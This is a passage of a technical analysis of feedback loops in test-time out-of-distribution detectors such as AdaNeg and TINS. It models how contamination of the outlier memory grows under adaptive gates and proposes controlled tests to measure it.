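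$$b = 0.005 + 0.05c$$

The next set of images to fill the memory then has the contamination

$$c_{next} = \frac{10b}{0.4+10b}$$

With a clean memory, $b$ is 0.005 and the formula gives 11% contamination, and a static gate would stay there. With an adaptive gate, 11% contamination raises $b$ to about 0.0106, which raises contamination in the next set of images to 21%. Contamination then rises to 28%, 32% and 34%, and eventually settles near 37%. By then the gate admits about 2.4% of ID images, nearly five times the original rate.

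The effect depends strongly on the mixture:

| ID:OOD | Contamination with a static gate | With feedback | Further errors per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 1.2% | 1.4% | 0.125 |
| 10:1 | 11% | 37% | 1.25 |
| 100:1 | 56% | 93% | 12.5 |

The last column gives the number of additional ID images that one wrongly stored image lets in before it leaves the memory, assuming that the memory is still mostly clean and replaces its oldest images first. If the memory has $M$ places, one error raises contamination by $1/M$ and the admission rate of ID images by $0.05/M$. With $r$ ID images per outlier, about $rM/0.4$ ID images arrive before new outliers have replaced the whole memory. The error therefore causes

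$$\frac{rM}{0.4}\times\frac{0.05}{M} = \frac{0.05\,r}{0.4}$$

further errors. The size of the memory cancels out.

Errors die out if each one causes, on average, fewer than one further error. With more than 8 ID images per outlier, each error causes more than one, and errors multiply until the memory fills so quickly that each stays for a shorter time. At 10 ID images per outlier, a single error would sustain a contamination of 20%, even if the gate never admitted an ID image while the memory was clean.

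The 0.05 is an assumption, and the real value could be much smaller. It should also differ between methods. For example, CoEvo never removes words it has added to its list, so one bad word can keep causing errors for the rest of the stream.

The model also omits that correctly stored outliers help an adaptive gate recognize more outliers, which dilutes the errors. If the admission rate of outliers rose from 40% to 60% and everything else stayed the same, contamination at 10:1 would settle at 20% instead of 37%. An adaptive gate could therefore do more good than harm, or the reverse.

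### What the published tests show about feedback

The most direct evidence comes from TANL, whose FPR95 rose by two to three points when its gate kept using the words selected at the start. Adapting the gate therefore helped overall in the standard test. Errors could still reinforce themselves when outliers are rare, because the model predicts little feedback in a balanced stream but a lot at 100:1.

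Results for different mixtures cannot show on their own whether admission errors reinforce themselves. Self-reinforcing errors could explain why the FPR95 of TINS rises sharply between 10:1 and 50:1. But AdaNeg also gets worse as outliers become rare, and its errors cannot reinforce themselves because its gate is static.

Yang and colleagues also varied the cut-off below which TINS learns from an image. TINS learns nothing from the stream at a cut-off of 0, and its results were stable over a wide range of positive values. A higher cut-off admits more ID images as well as more outliers. If errors multiplied quickly, raising the cut-off should have made results noticeably worse, so their stability suggests that feedback in TINS is weak on the Four-OOD benchmark. However, these tests kept all of the method's safeguards, so a version without them could behave differently.

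OODD's memory can consist almost entirely of wrongly admitted ID images without these errors reinforcing themselves. In Yang and colleagues' test with 10,000 ID images and 100 outliers, only about 51 outliers would have arrived in the first ten batches of 512 images, enough to fill 2.5% of the queue. Yet AUROC stabilized over these batches instead of collapsing. Storing many ID images is therefore not enough to make a detector fail, at least when the gate is static and the score uses the fifth-nearest stored image.

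### When an image is compared with itself

A wrong admission can also appear to confirm itself immediately, even with a static gate. Zhang and Zhang's printed algorithm for AdaNeg stores an image before scoring it, so the detector compares the image with a proxy that already includes it. Zhang and Zhang do not discuss this effect, and the analysis below applies only to code that follows the printed order.

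If AdaNeg stores an image with vector $v$ under label $y$, the sample-adaptive proxy for that label becomes

$$c_y^{sa} = \mathrm{norm}\left(v + \sum_u e^{-\beta(1-\cos(v,u))}\,u\right)$$

where the sum runs over the label's text vector and the other images in the row. The image's own vector gets the full weight of 1, compared with 0.11 for a neighbour with a cosine of 0.60.

Suppose a husky in the snow has a NegLabel score of 0.20, and AdaNeg stores it under the negative word "snowfield". That row already holds nine snow scenes, which have a cosine of 0.60 with the husky and with one another. The row for "husky" holds ten huskies, which have a cosine of 0.80 with the new image and with one another. If these are the only two rows that matter, the order of the steps decides the result:

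| Order of steps | Cosine with the "snowfield" proxy | Cosine with the "husky" proxy | Adaptive score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, then store | 0.75 | 0.88 | almost 1 |
| Store, then score | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.002 |

In the first case, comparison with the ten stored huskies correctly identifies the new one. In the second, the image's own vector outweighs them, so the adaptive score has the same error as the gate. AdaNeg's final score is 0.30 in the first case and 0.20 in the second, which is the largest difference its memory can make.

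The task-adaptive proxy, which is a plain average, is much less sensitive. Storing the husky first raises its cosine with the "snowfield" proxy only from 0.75 to 0.80. Its cosine with the "husky" proxy is still higher, at 0.88, so the adaptive score stays close to 1.

Self-comparison also limits where AdaNeg's improvement can come from. Suppose the adaptive score exactly matched the gate's decision, with 0 for every image stored as an outlier and 1 for every image stored as ID. It would then add 0.1 to the final scores of the stored ID images and nothing to those of the stored outliers. Since the stored ID images already have higher NegLabel scores, the order of the stored images would not change. Any improvement would have to involve images that AdaNeg does not store, either because their scores fall between the two cut-offs or because the row is full of images with more extreme scores.

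There should be many such images. The ImageNet test set has 50 images per class, and each row has ten slots. If all 50 images of a class pass the gate in random order and reach the right row, AdaNeg stores about 26 of them at some point. If 500 outliers reach the row of one negative word, it stores about 49. Self-comparison could affect about half of the ID images but only about a tenth of the outliers in a crowded row.

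Matching a stored image against itself could raise or lower accuracy. It gives a correctly stored ID image a high adaptive score even if no other image in the memory resembles it, but it also prevents the score from correcting a misjudged image. The sample-adaptive and task-adaptive scores perform almost equally well in Zhang and Zhang's tests, which suggests that the net effect is small.

An ablation could measure the effect directly by computing each image's adaptive score before storing the image, with everything else unchanged. It should report the stored images separately, because averaging over the whole stream could hide a large effect on a few images. The same test would be more important for CoEvo, whose final score depends mostly on the stored images.

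The calculation also suggests a way to find errors in a memory. A detector could periodically compare each stored image with all the others. The husky under "snowfield" would then stand out because it is closer to the "husky" row. But if the detector removed images on this basis, whether each image stayed would depend on the others in memory. If the "snowfield" row already held many huskies, they could wrongly pass the check.

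### How well the safeguards work

In ablations on the Four-OOD benchmark, three safeguards each lowered average FPR95 by about three to six points: the penalty in TINS for texts that resemble ID images, InterNeg's filter based on ID images, and TTL's second loss for misjudged ID images. These gains may not come from preventing wrong admissions. The penalty in TINS, for example, also moves texts learned from real outliers away from the ID classes, which could make them better negatives even in a stream with no wrong admissions. Yang and colleagues support their explanation with a plot of the scores, in which the lowest-scoring ID images overlap less with the outliers under TINS than under InterNeg. However, the two methods also group the negatives differently, so the plot doesn't isolate the penalty's effect.

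Part of the gate on TTL's second loss is adaptive. Ye and colleagues argue that the influence of misjudged ID images grows from batch to batch. The provisional labels come from a base detector that TTL does not change, so errors in one batch don't cause more wrong labels in the next. Their influence can still accumulate, because each batch may train the OOD prompts on the same mistake.

The second loss is meant to stop this by splitting the suspected outliers according to the adapted prompts. This works as long as misjudged huskies match the OOD prompts less well than real outliers do. But if earlier batches have already pulled the prompts towards huskies, a husky might get an OOD probability of 0.85 while an unlisted dog breed gets 0.50. The split would then put the husky among the reliable outliers, and the loss would raise its OOD probability further.

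There is less evidence for AdaNeg's safeguards. The gap between its cut-offs has only a small effect in the standard test, where few ID images should enter the outlier memory anyway. Better evidence comes from AdaGap, which changes only the gate and gains 7.9 points at 1000:1. No published ablation isolates the effect of the entropy rule.

Frozen pseudo-labels, as in AdaND, prevent the feedback loop completely, but they can't improve as the detector learns. TANL's comparison of its two gates gives some idea of how much is lost as a result. Freezing the labels also doesn't remove the original errors. In Cao and colleagues' tests, Tent's $Acc_H$ was 11.5 points lower when it filtered the stream itself than when it learned only from true ID images, though the tests don't show how much of this loss came from feedback.

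### How to measure the feedback

The published results for AdaNeg, OODD and TINS measure detection accuracy but not contamination, so they can't show how contamination changes during a stream.

Because benchmarks include true labels, an evaluator could easily record the label of every image that enters the outlier memory and report contamination after every 1,000 admissions. A steady rise would not prove feedback, since the images may become harder or the outliers rarer.

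A controlled test would run the detector twice on the same stream, once with a normal memory and once with, say, 100 known ID images planted in the outlier memory at the start. The evaluator would count how many more ID images the gate wrongly admits in the second run. With AdaNeg's gate, the difference must be zero. With an adaptive gate, 20 additional errors would mean that each planted error causes 0.2 more on average, so the errors would die out, while more than 100 would mean that they multiply. The test should include streams with 10 and 100 ID images per outlier, because a gate that is stable in a balanced stream may not be stable in these.
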